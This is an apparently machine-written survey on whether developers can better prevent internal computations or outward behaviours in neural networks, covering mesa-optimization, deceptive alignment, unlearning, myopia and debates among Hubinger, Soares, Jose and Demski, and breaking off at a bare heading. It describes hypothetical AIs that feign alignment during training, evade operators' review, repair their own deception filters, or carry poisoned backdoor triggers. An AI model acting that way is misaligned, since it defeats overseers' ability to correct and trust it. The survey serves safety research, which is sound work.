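# Preventing Internal Computations Versus Preventing Behaviours in Trained Neural Networks

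## What it means to target an internal computation or an outward behaviour

Developers choose the general form of a neural network, and a training process sets the numbers that determine what it does. Training can produce unsafe properties that nobody asked for. For example, the network may mislead its users or give a stranger working instructions for a weapon. To prevent such a property, developers must first specify it, which they can do in two ways. A *mechanism-defined target* specifies the property by the network's internal computation, whatever the network outputs. A *behaviour-defined target* specifies it by what the network outputs, or what someone can get it to output, whatever computation produces that output.

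### How training settles on a computation

Networks consist of simple units joined together. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, starts from a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. This output is the unit's activation. With both weights at 1, the unit computes OR if the bias is −0.5 and AND if it is −1.5. A single unit cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, whatever its weights, but three units can. One computes OR, another computes NAND (the opposite of AND), and the third computes the AND of their outputs. Units joined in this way can form any logic circuit, so a network can in principle compute anything that a computer program can.

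Developers set the weights of a large network by gradient descent, not by hand. They first pick a loss J, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones on a set of examples. Each step of gradient descent then changes every weight θ by −ε ∂J/∂θ, where ε is a small positive number, to lower the loss slightly. The procedure stops when the slope of the loss is nearly zero, which guarantees only a local minimum.

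A loss of this kind depends only on the outputs, so it cannot distinguish between two networks that compute XOR in different ways. Three different units can also compute XOR. One fires only on the input (1, 0), another only on (0, 1), and the third takes the OR of those two units. Both networks are right on all four inputs, so any loss computed from outputs gives them the same score. If a developer had forbidden hidden units that compute the OR of the inputs, only the NAND network would break that rule, and the loss would not penalize it. Which network training produces depends on the starting weights and the path training takes to reduce the loss, unless the developer adds a term computed from the weights or activations.

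Larger networks can also produce the same behaviour through different internal computations. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence item by item and carry activations forward) that report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The team copied the activations of a few hidden units from a run on one sequence into a run on another, and looked for the smallest set of units that transferred the first run's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. The team also constructed a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain with identical output probabilities at a fixed delay after the input. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, however many trials are run, but recording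 a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) illustrates that the weights and hidden activations of two-layer linear networks can drift continuously while the output stays fixed.

Different internal computations can score well. Few people care if they differ only in whether the network stores a parity bit in two units or three, but the difference affects safety when the developers would have rejected one of the computations had they known about it.

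### Learned search as a property of structure

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the standard example of a target defined by mechanism in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and its input-output behaviour is not enough to tell. They use the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle effectively but runs no search, since its designer did the searching. Image classifiers are generally similar, in that training has optimized them for low error but they do not optimize anything themselves.

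Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through weights for those with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and its loss or reward the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is used as the opposite of *meta*), and the criterion it searches by is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to yield good performance in training. Suppose the reward depends on a lamp, and pressing a button always turns the lamp on ten seconds later, while nothing else turns it on. A network that searches for ways to press the button and one that searches for ways to light the lamp will behave identically in this setting.

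The obvious remedy is to align the mesa-objective with the base objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem. They also raise the alternative of having no mesa-optimizers at all, and write that this may be better than solving inner alignment if a way to prevent them is found. The loss might then not need to be as exact, because a network that does not optimize is less likely to push a slightly wrong objective to an extreme. In 2019 they did not claim to know whether prevention is feasible.

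Learned search is an imprecise target. Hubinger and colleagues admit that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to check a given network for one and hampers formal verification. A developer who bans a computation must also decide when two networks run the same one, such as whether parity in two units is the same mechanism as parity in three. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats interpretations as causal models of what a network does. It proposes a criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent and relates that criterion to the similarity of the networks' internal representations.

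According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, the ultimate worry is a system that pushes towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. If search is not necessary, developers could prevent it entirely and still get such a system from a large collection of heuristics.

### Hazardous knowledge as what someone can elicit

Hazardous knowledge is information or skill that would help someone cause serious harm, and the concern here is what a model can be made to output. A model that could work out a synthesis route from harmless chemistry would be dangerous in this sense, whereas one that stored the route would not be if no prompt or further training could bring it out. The definition is therefore behavioural, and it covers the model's ordinary answers, its responses to hostile prompts and, where outsiders can get the weights, its outputs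 after further training.

Work on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove something from a trained model, often blurs this distinction. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removal methods, which aim to eliminate the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters, from suppression methods, which target information in the outputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term, is stricter. It judges unlearning against a model retrained without the data in question, and does not count making certain strings less likely as deletion. It also notes that the retrained model might produce similar outputs if the information survives in the rest of the data. This standard is sensible for a privacy request but seems wrong for hazardous knowledge, because a deletion could meet it perfectly and leave a model that still explains how to synthesise a dangerous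 substance.

The absence of a behaviour also doesn't reliably show that the computation behind it is gone. In *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), most of twelve unlearning methods for image classifiers left the relevant features in the intermediate layers, where a small change to the activations made the classifier recognise the forgotten class again.

### Deception, which is mixed

Deception does not sit cleanly on either side. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from a formula in philosophy: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. They turn it into conditions on a game, which they draw as a graph of causes. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

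1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

The intention clause excludes a submarine that signals the true position of a minefield to another vessel, which misreads the signal because of noise. The clause about S's belief excludes a tennis umpire who makes a wrong call but believes it is correct.

Ward and colleagues define an agent's beliefs and intentions by its behaviour, including how it would have behaved in other situations, although both terms suggest internal mechanisms. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ to be true and would have acted differently had it known φ to be false. It intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for deciding as it did, meaning that it would have decided otherwise if the effect had already been in place.

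Their worked example is a war game between S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and then attacks or holds off. S gets 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one. At one equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, and T has no reason to change because holding off is right nine times in ten. When S is weak, all three conditions hold. T acts as though S were strong, and would attack if it knew S was weak. S defends in order to prevent the attack, and could have played honestly if T were not going to attack either way. And S does not believe that it is strong, because its behaviour does not depend on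 its strength.

By the same test, a strong S does not believe that it is strong either, even though it has just observed its own strength. The test treats belief as a pattern in S's policy, regardless of what S has registered internally. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) state in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that these definitions refer only to agent behaviour. Ward and colleagues concede that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour. A tester can run every counterfactual in a game with a handful of variables, but can only approximate them for a language model, where several accounts of the model's internal computation may fit all its answers.

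Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, avoid the difficulty by defining deception without reference to the deceiver's states, as the production of outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs. They take this definition from Park and colleagues (2024), although Park's own wording, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), includes a purpose, because the false beliefs serve "the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". Shi and colleagues imagine a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model could produce this sentence for three reasons. It may lack the facts and be completing a familiar pattern. It may have the evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves.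 They call only the third case strategic deception, and they ask for functional evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the user as a way to advance it, and selects outputs on that basis.

The narrower sense of deception, which requires intent, matters more for prevention because Shi and colleagues expect changing the training signal to help with misleading by-products of training but not to be enough for strategic deception. Intentional deception is also harder to target, especially if deception has no mechanism separate from ordinary planning, as some argue.

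Deceptive alignment is a special case that is defined mechanistically. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for a mesa-optimizer that performs well on the base objective during training in order to pursue a different objective later. They give three conditions: its objective extends across weight updates, it models that training is selecting it for some base objective, and it expects the threat of modification to go away. In their toy example, an agent on a three-by-three grid plays five episodes, and only the first two can lead to an update. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B. If the agent heads for B at once, the update replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and then switches, it reaches B three times.

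An AI can deceive without being deceptively aligned. The forum post *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* describes an AI that developers train to increase a bank balance, and that learns to send fraudulent emails. It lies deliberately, but it need not know that it is in training, or even that it is an AI. A commenter on the post gives the opposite case, in which an attacker poisons a model so that a secret string in the prompt triggers destructive behaviour. This model passes every test that lacks the string, much as a deceptively aligned one would, though its internal mechanism may amount to an if-statement. Another commenter objects that the post's definition requires too much situational awareness, since the 2019 account requires only that the network have a model of the optimization pressure on it. This disagreement is about what must happen inside the network, and the network's outputs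 in training would not resolve it.

### Three strengths of "unlearnable"

A large enough network can implement any program, so no property is unlearnable in principle. "Unlearnable" always means that a network does not acquire the property under a stated training procedure, data and budget, and people use the term for claims of very different strength.

In its weakest form, the claim is only that one network, trained on particular data from a particular random start, lacks the property. A network trained from another start may have it. He and colleagues compared small language models that differed only in random seed and found that some needed two attention heads (components that move information between words) to carry the answer to a simple grammatical task, while others needed three.

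A stronger claim is that no run of a training procedure, or almost none, produces a network with the property. Hubinger and colleagues use "reachability" to describe how difficult it is for the base optimizer to find a given algorithm. Sometimes the form of the model rules the property out. For example, a tabular model, which learns a separate answer for every input, can never be a mesa-optimizer. More often, the obstacle would be that gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it may never reach a search algorithm if a partly formed one scores worse than none. A property can also be reachable even if training doesn't favour it. Simple rules suffice for perfect tic-tac-toe, so nothing pushes a network towards search there, but search may still be reachable.

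The remaining claim is that someone who trains the finished network further to restore the property will not succeed within a given number of steps or examples. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines a small-scale version of this problem, testing whether a feature that a network has stopped recognising is gone or whether a small change can bring it back. Relearning tests on language models check the same thing for hazardous knowledge. A claim about the original procedure is not enough to establish resistance to relearning. A procedure might never produce a dangerous skill and still leave a network that can learn the skill from a hundred examples, because an attacker can train it on data the developers did not use. Developers who release their weights therefore need a claim about relearning. For learned search or deceptive alignment, where the concern is that ordinary training will produce the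 property unintentionally, a claim about the procedure is probably more appropriate.

### The target and the means

The kind of target does not determine where developers intervene. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes suppression methods that act on the input, on the hidden state in the middle of the network, or on the scores the model uses to pick its next word. A method that rewrites the hidden state acts on internals, but its target is behavioural because it aims to stop the model from outputting certain content.

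Developers can also target a behaviour by changing the training conditions. Sahbane and colleagues trained an agent on the war game after cutting the causal path from S's decision to T's decision, so that S had nothing to gain from influencing T. S learned the honest policy. In another game, S could earn reward only by influencing T, so the same cut left it with nothing to learn. Shielding, which checks each candidate policy for deception and falls back on a known safe policy if it finds any, found the best honest policy in both games. These results are only a proof of concept, because the games last one step and the check can run through every possible setting.

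Developers can try to prevent an internal computation indirectly, by changing what training requires of the network. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping training tasks narrow, on the hypothesis that diverse environments favour search, and they expect a penalty on computing time to discourage search too. Developers can also act directly, by selecting networks partly on their inner workings. Penalties on the size of weights already do this, but very coarsely, and in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues judged anything finer out of reach because tools for reading networks were too limited. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, could in principle add a finer term to the training objective.

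The target determines what counts as success, regardless of where the intervention is applied. An edit to the hidden state that targets hazardous knowledge succeeds if nobody can elicit the knowledge afterwards. Training on narrow tasks to prevent learned search succeeds only if the network runs no search, and good behaviour cannot show that. In the table, deception is classified as a behavioural target because Sahbane and colleagues use Ward's functional definition.

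| Target | Change the data, reward or training set-up | Act on the network's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism-defined | Against learned search, Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping training tasks narrow | Against misaligned mesa-optimizers, Hubinger and colleagues suggest selecting networks partly by their inner workings |
| Behaviour-defined | Against deception, Sahbane and colleagues cut the agent's influence on its target during training | Against unwanted content, *SoK* describes methods that alter the hidden state |

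## Arguments over which kind of target is easier to prevent

Researchers have argued on general grounds about whether internal computations or outward behaviours are easier to prevent. Much of this argument took place on research forums between 2019 and 2024, and it was more about deception and learned search than about hazardous knowledge.

### Preserving myopia to prevent deception

Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, argues that developers should look for an earlier change that deception depends on, and not wait for deception itself. His candidate is the loss of myopia. A system is myopic if it cares only about its present output and not about later consequences. The argument has three premises:

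1. A network cannot become deceptively aligned while it is myopic.
2. Training changes a network gradually, so the network stops being myopic some time before it can fool the people and tools that check it.
3. During that interval, developers can detect the loss of myopia and undo it.

If all three hold, developers can prevent deceptive alignment without ever having to recognise a deceptive network.

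The first premise is close to true by definition for deceptive alignment, because Hubinger and colleagues require an objective that extends across weight updates, which a myopic network lacks. But the premise fails for deception in the wider sense, because a chatbot whose only objective is the user's approval of its current answer can still lie to get it.

The other two premises depend on what developers can check during training. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) describes the guarantee he wants in terms of "acceptability", a notion he takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A standard of acceptability has to meet two conditions. Developers can be happy with any model that always meets the standard and performs well on average, and always meeting it doesn't make a hard task much harder. A model can make honest mistakes, or fail to do anything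 interesting, and still be acceptable. For example, an AI that plans deliveries may sometimes choose a slow route but must never mislead the dispatcher, and this restriction should not make planning much harder. Hubinger's candidates for acceptability include non-deception, myopia and corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction and shutdown).

The simplest way to get acceptability would be to reward it along with performance. Hubinger gives three reasons why this may not be enough. First, the reward secures good behaviour only on average, and only in situations like those in training. Second, a network that searches may search for something other than what the loss measures. Third, a deceptive network would behave acceptably during training and misbehave later, perhaps on an input that no tester could construct. He therefore wants an overseer that inspects the network's internals. This overseer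 would be an amplified version of the model itself, such as a person who can consult the model, so a deceptive model would be overseeing itself.

Hubinger answers that the guarantee has to hold only along the paths training could take, not for every possible network. Suppose the developers save a copy of the network after every update, and a trusted copy remains a reliable overseer for the next 1,000 updates. If they check after 500, the trusted copy can still examine the newer ones. When it finds a problem, it checks the middle copy, then the middle of whichever half contains the first bad one, and so on. If the problem persists once it appears, nine checks are enough to find the update that introduced it. The developers then retrain from just before that update in a way that fixes the problem. The 1,000 updates are how long a network takes to become able to fool its overseer, and it may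 become unacceptable sooner than that. Myopia is useful here because the overseer can detect early that a network has stopped being myopic.

However, a model may become deceptive after training ends. Hubinger notes that a model might be non-deceptive only because it has not had enough time to think or lacks information about its situation. An overseer would have to rule out deception both in the model's present state and in every situation it might meet in deployment.

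Hubinger also says that the overseer should be uncertain by default, and approve a network only if it is transparent enough that any unacceptable behaviour would be visible. This protects against a clever deceiver, but it also means that developers must find a competitive network that is acceptable and can be shown to be so. He calls this the most critical condition. Even if a network could easily be myopic, it could be hard to verify that it is.

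### Whether late detection is hopeless

Hubinger makes a stronger claim in support of early intervention. He says developers have already lost if they can be handed an arbitrary model and asked whether it is deceptive. Matthew Barnett thinks this is probably false unless the model is much smarter than its overseer. He proposes training an overseer end to end to detect deception, much as an image-generating system can be trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The second network learns which signs are useful without being given a list of them.

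Barnett prefers this to tools that summarise a network for a human reader, because a summary has to leave things out. He imagines a network that recognises cars and contains a check for dim light. The network will be deployed at night, and it starts misbehaving when the check detects dim light. The tool omits the check from its summary because it looks like a harmless way to cope with different lighting, so the overseer never sees it.

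An end-to-end detector is difficult to train because it needs examples of networks known to be deceptive and others known to be honest, and it has to generalise from them to networks whose deception may look quite different. Barnett concedes that his alternative is impossible if the overseer is a human, since nobody can train a human end to end. He also agrees that monitoring the path of training would greatly strengthen a safety guarantee, and disputes only the claim that all other approaches are doomed.

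His car example is a problem for Hubinger too, because a summary could also omit the signs that a network has stopped being myopic. But a network that is not yet deceptive has no reason to hide those signs, so tools for early detection don't have to work against a network that is trying to evade them, as tools for late detection do. This is an advantage for the earlier target if the network stops being myopic some time before it becomes deceptive.

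### The cost of staying myopic

Myopia is easiest to criticise on the second condition of acceptability, because many useful tasks take a long time. An AI managing a building project should accept a delay this week to avoid a worse one next month, but it has no reason to do so if it optimises only its present output. A person could supply the foresight by judging each step the AI proposes, but the project would then be limited by what that person can foresee, and competitors whose systems plan further ahead would do better. Myopia may therefore suit a system that answers single questions but impair one that runs a project too severely to be acceptable.

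Rewarding a network only for immediate results does not guarantee that it will have only short-term goals, because a reward computed from outputs does not determine the network's goals.

Developers may not need full myopia. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) presents a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates, without sacrificing performance. The method uses the reward the agent predicts it would get if it could prevent updates without penalty. An agent with such a goal could plan months ahead and still lack the motive behind deceptive alignment, which is to protect its goal from its trainers. If the claim holds, corrigibility meets the second condition of acceptability better than myopia does. But the result concerns which goal an agent should have, and developers would still need to train a network to have it.

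### Deep deceptiveness

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, argues that training an AI not to deceive would fail even with better detectors, an argument known as "deep deceptiveness". He illustrates it with a story about an AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by humans. Its developers trained it against deceptive outputs, which gave it internal mechanisms that shut down deceptive thoughts as they begin.

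The trouble starts when the AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions. It checks them by simplifying the plan and looking for flaws in the simplified version, a method that training has recently rewarded. It finds that very long instructions have led to long delays at the laboratory. Extrapolating, it estimates a more than 1% chance that this batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

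The delays occur because operators review long instructions and sometimes discard them. The developers had kept the discarded cases out of the AI's memory so that it would not learn to resist interruption. The AI therefore has no record showing that a rejection is harmless, and it has been trained to be careful not to lock up resources by accident.

The system cannot think about how to avoid the operators' review, because the filter blocks that thought, but it can still investigate obstacles. In one line of reasoning, it tries to shorten the instructions. In another, it looks for what causes delays and finds that novelty matters as well as length, and that delays correlate with the style of questions the operators ask that day. The filter then starts to cut the reasoning off.

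A monitoring process detects that the work has stalled and restarts it, but it stalls again. The monitor then tries another general method, translating the problem into an abstract form and solving it there. The AI represents the laboratory and its operators as a graph, with numbers on the links for how carefully each operator tends to check. It has used the same format for strategy games and routing network traffic. By searching the graph, the AI finds that it should send a dozen or so small requests first and then submit the long one on a particular weekday. This plan gets around its overseers, although the AI never reasoned about deceiving them.

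The filter had never worked on graphs, and making it do so might damage the AI's ability to play games or route traffic. At the end of the story, the monitor translates the solution back into laboratory instructions, where it makes perfect sense. As a result, the AI notices that its thinking does not work normally on some topics, and it starts fixing the fault.

Stated without the story, the argument runs as follows:

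1. Whether deceiving the operators would serve an AI's objectives is a fact about the world, not about the AI.
2. Developers want an AI that is good at discovering and using such facts, by combining general methods in new ways.
3. A filter trained on recognisable deception does not cover all the new combinations, and a filter on the general methods would damage reasoning.

Soares concludes that penalising deception may look successful in a weak system and then fail as the system becomes more capable.

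The argument applies to deception as a behaviour-defined target, because its claim is that no single kind of computation produces the behaviour. Under Ward and colleagues' functional definition, the AI's plan could count as deception if it left the operators with a false belief. The AI chooses the day because of the review, and would otherwise have sent the batch at once. The argument applies equally to a ban on "deceptive thoughts", a mechanism-defined target, because the AI has no such thoughts. It is much weaker against a ban on something broader, such as planning for later consequences.

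Soares acknowledges that the story is fanciful and far too specific. It shows that the failure is conceivable, but not how likely it is. The third premise is also weaker than the story suggests, because a filter could examine the consequences of a finished plan instead of the thoughts that led to it. It could check whether the operators would object if they understood why the AI had chosen that weekday. This check would apply to plans the AI found using a graph without forbidding it to use graphs. Soares could reply that the filter would then have to understand the consequences as well as the AI does. That is a demanding requirement, but it is not the same as crippling the AI.

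### Soares's ways out, and his answer to early detection

Soares sees two ways to solve the problem. Developers could build an AI whose objectives would not benefit from deception, so that it could freely consider whether to deceive and conclude that it should not. Or they could ensure that an AI whose objectives would benefit from deception never combines its thoughts in a way that exploits this fact, which he thinks would require a deep understanding of how its thoughts combine.

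In *Truth and Advantage*, Soares divides the second route into keeping the AI from noticing the fact and keeping it from acting on it. He illustrates the difficulty of the first with the example of trying to stop an AI from learning that the Earth is round. Feeding it flat-earth writings works while it is ignorant, but eventually it learns about the shadows in Alexandria and Syene and uses trigonometry to work out the Earth's circumference. Developers cannot forbid trigonometry without ruining the AI. Soares expects it to be just as hard to keep an AI from acting on a fact, though he admits he gives little defence of this.

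The same example is an argument against expecting to catch deception in its early stages. Soares denies that an AI must be slightly confident that the Earth is round before it is very confident, even though gradient descent works in small steps. The precursors are a clumsy grasp of trigonometry, shadows and maps, and once these are in place the AI can reach the conclusion all at once. The property an overseer measures may therefore change suddenly during gradual training.

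This is a strong objection to watching for slight deceptiveness, but Hubinger proposes watching for a change in what the system cares about, which could come well before any particular deceptive plan. If the laboratory AI had been indifferent to everything after its present output, the predicted delay would not have been a problem for it to solve. Myopia is therefore one way of making Soares's fact false, at least for deception that brings a later benefit. The disagreement then returns to how much capability is lost, because an AI indifferent to delays would probably manage a long research project poorly.

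### Specifying the goal instead of banning the thought

Jose (2023), in *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, supports part of Soares's argument with a case from artificial life. Around 2000, Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast the simulated organisms he was studying replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and pause their replication there. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they began to speed up at random, so some passed the test. Selection produced this deceptive behaviour because it helped organisms avoid deletion, although none of them had a deceptive thought that anyone could have found.

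Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Jose compares this to watching for something dangerous and then shutting the system down, which does not reassure him about AI because the danger might be noticed too late. A commenter on the post instead emphasises that Ofria had made the normal environment penalise fast replication too, so an organism gained nothing by behaving well in a test. On this reading, Ofria made Soares's fact false. His target had always been a behaviour, and he could prevent it once he measured it in the normal environment. However, replication rate is easy to measure in any environment, unlike whether a complicated plan will mislead someone.

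Jose proposes specifying the AI's goals much more strongly than a ban on deceptive goals does. This still targets an internal mechanism, but the aim is to instil one rather than prevent one. The laboratory AI could have recognised that its plan would get round the operators, but it wasn't checking for that. If its goals had included not deceiving the operators, it could have used the same general methods that produced the plan to find what was wrong with it. Greater capability would then help to prevent deception, whereas under a filter it helps the AI get round the filter. To instil such goals, Jose wants researchers to find out how networks represent objectives, read off the objective of a given network, and train on whether they approve of it.

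This remedy is sound in principle, but it addresses deep deceptiveness only if developers can read and steer the objective reliably. A commenter asks what would have happened if Ofria had checked his organisms for features that usually go with slow replication. Presumably they would have evolved to keep the features and replicate fast anyway. Jose answers a related worry by saying that a sufficiently robust representation of the goal would not leave such a gap, but this is a demanding condition. Another commenter observes that if these problems were solved, developers would hardly need to worry about deceptiveness separately, because the AI would be aligned. Soares likewise says that making the fact false is as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

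The later post *Difficulty classes for alignment properties* (Jose, 2024) nevertheless gives a reason to prefer mechanism targets. Jose argues that deception depends on both the AI and its environment, so an overseer judging whether an action will deceive someone has to predict the action's effects in a complicated world. Whether a network contains a certain circuit, or what its internal search aims at, depends only on the network and is, in Jose's view, much more feasible to evaluate.

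One commenter replies that this standard is too demanding, because developers care whether an AI tries to deceive them and can study that in simple environments where the consequences are clear. Jose accepts that such studies provide some evidence but expects the environment to matter. He thinks this kind of deception is less likely when an AI is inserting backdoors into code than when it is explaining why a protein recipe is safe, because the second setting offers many more indirect ways to mislead. Together, his two posts imply that mechanisms are easier to check, but that checking them can miss deception that no single mechanism produces.

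### Controllers that do no search

The best-known mechanism target is learned search. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Hubinger said he singles it out because a system that searches through many possible plans puts a great deal of selection power behind the criterion it uses to choose among them. It therefore matters very much what that criterion is. If developers could prevent search, no such criterion would exist.

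Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that this covers only one of two things called optimization. A *selection* process generates candidates, gets a score for each, and outputs a good one at the end. A *control* process has to act as it goes. His main example is a heat-seeking missile, which follows only one path and must use partial feedback along the way. It may have a simple model of where its target is and an objective defined in that model, yet compute its course from fixed formulas without comparing alternatives. Demski is not sure that real missiles work like this, but his argument only requires that one could.

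The argument against a ban on search follows from the example:

1. A system can be dangerous because it steers effectively towards a bad outcome.
2. A controller with a world model and a goal can steer in this way without generating and scoring candidates.
3. A ban on learned search excludes only systems that generate and score candidates.

A network could therefore comply with the ban and still be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues suggested penalizing computing time to discourage search, but that penalty might not rule out such a network either, because following a formula takes little computation.

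Banning world models as well is unrealistic for capable systems. Richens, Everitt and Abel, in *General agents need world models* (2025), prove that any agent that can generalise to multi-step goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. Better performance and more complex goals require a more accurate model. Any competent agent will therefore have one ingredient of a dangerous controller, though the result doesn't imply that the agent also searches.

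Defenders of the ban on search can say that controllers without search are limited to fairly simple tasks. A formula may be enough to reach a known target, but it is harder to believe that fixed rules could also choose the target, plot a course and evade countermeasures that nobody anticipated. Demski agrees that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as chess programs do, but he thinks systems become "agent-like" somewhere before that stage. He also expects that a controller's misalignment could be severe but would not involve an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is safe to stop. If he is right, a ban on search would remove one of the worst dangers but leave others.

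The ban would also have stopped Soares's laboratory AI, which found its plan by searching a graph. But that AI used the same kind of search for legitimate problems, so the ban would have made it much less useful. Hubinger considered a similar trade-off, in which developers would train a purely predictive model, verify that it had learned no optimization procedure, and let a person with transparency tools use its knowledge to make decisions. He was unsure whether this combination could compete with systems that choose actions for themselves.

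### The lack of an agreed definition of search

Hubinger and colleagues admitted that the term "optimizer" is imprecise, and the imprecision has proved hard to remove. Demski considers several ways to separate selection from control and finds a problem with each. One is that a selection process gets perfect feedback on every option, but chess programs search using rough estimates of how good a position is, and a thermostat with a perfect reading of the temperature still does not search. Another is that only the final result matters in selection, whereas every step counts in control, but evolution is a selection process and has no final result. Demski ends up somewhat confused about the distinction, and suggests that it may separate ways of analysing a system as much as kinds of system.

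Researchers also disagree about what counts as search. Some count only the enumeration and evaluation of possible actions. Others include any general process that takes an objective and returns something that scores well on it. A ban based on the narrow definition would allow a network that has memorised the results of a search, even though it might give the same answers as one that runs the search and be just as worrying. If the definition is broad enough, every system that deserves to be called intelligent performs search, so a ban would exclude every useful system.

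In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues use "mesa-optimization" in another sense, for a learned process that runs within a single pass through a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They hypothesise that transformers perform so well because they are biased towards this process. The process need not involve a search over plans for acting in the world. Banning mesa-optimization in this sense could remove the source of the network's ability, with no clear gain in safety.

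It may not be necessary to define the target. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a model that predicts sensor readings. In training, readings look good because the sensors reflect what is really there. Later they might look good because someone has tampered with the sensors. ARC has looked for training strategies that rely only on the second explanation being different from the normal one, so that nobody has to describe tampering in advance. It suggests that the approach may also help to identify treacherous turns. This seems promising for mechanisms that are absent during normal operation, but less helpful against learned search, because a network that searches may well do so throughout training, which would make search part of the normal mechanism.

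### What each argument predicts

If Hubinger is right about myopia, then in training runs that end in deceptive alignment, a concern with later consequences should appear before the deception, early enough for overseers to act, and reversing it should prevent the deception. Runs in which the two appear together would count against him. If Barnett is right, detectors trained on some deceptive models should work on finished models of other kinds, provided those models are not much more capable than the detector. If the objection that myopia reduces performance is right, myopic systems should do noticeably worse on long tasks.

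*Deep deceptiveness* predicts that training against deception will suppress the forms it covers, that new forms will appear as models become more capable, and that filters broad enough to stop them will reduce general ability. The argument would be weakened if honesty trained in a few settings carried over to many unfamiliar ones, with little loss of general ability, in successively stronger models. Soares also expects success in weak models, so it is not much evidence either way, and his argument is hard to refute before the systems it concerns exist. Jose's remedy implies that a model whose goals really include honesty will become better at avoiding deception as it becomes more capable.

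If Demski's distinction holds, some networks will pursue goals competently in unfamiliar situations even though examiners find no search in them, and measures to prevent search will sometimes leave this behaviour intact. Learned search would be a better target than he suggests if goal-directed behaviour disappeared whenever search did. If the definitional objection is right, competent examiners with full access to the same network will disagree about whether it searches.

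## Theory of when training produces internal search

To keep a network from learning search, developers could restrict the tasks they train it on, bias training against search, or choose an architecture with too little capacity for it. The theory behind these options consists mostly of simple models and of proofs about small, idealised networks. It is useful because search is hard to recognise in a trained network, and developers would like to know before training when to expect it and what they would give up by avoiding it.

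### Why diverse tasks favour search

Hubinger and colleagues start from the hypothesis that any given level of performance requires a minimum amount of optimization. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies (rules for choosing actions) under consideration, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can do this optimization in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can do part of it when it runs by searching, much as a chess player can memorise openings or calculate during the game.

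Their model compares these two ways of spending effort. Suppose an environment contains many different instances, such as mazes, and each needs its own policy. The model has four quantities:

- N is the number of instances.
- P is the total optimization that training applies, in bits, and is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization that the network itself applies, by searching, in each instance.
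- f(x) is the part of P that training must spend to produce a network capable of x bits of search.

After paying for the search ability, training has P − f(x) bits left for tuning. No policy works in two instances, so training has to divide these bits among all N, and each instance gets (P − f(x))/N. The network's search goes entirely into whichever instance it is facing, so it adds the full x. If training settles on the x that gives each instance the most optimization, then

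x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], subject to f(x) ≤ P.

The constraint limits the total optimization that training can apply. One more bit of search takes about f′(x) bits of training, which would have added only f′(x)/N bits to each instance if used for tuning. More search is therefore worthwhile as long as f′(x) is below N, so a larger N favors search. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which had to optimize for so many situations that the fixed responses of plants stayed simple. Animals with nervous systems can instead work out a response to the situation they are in.

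### The price of a ban on search

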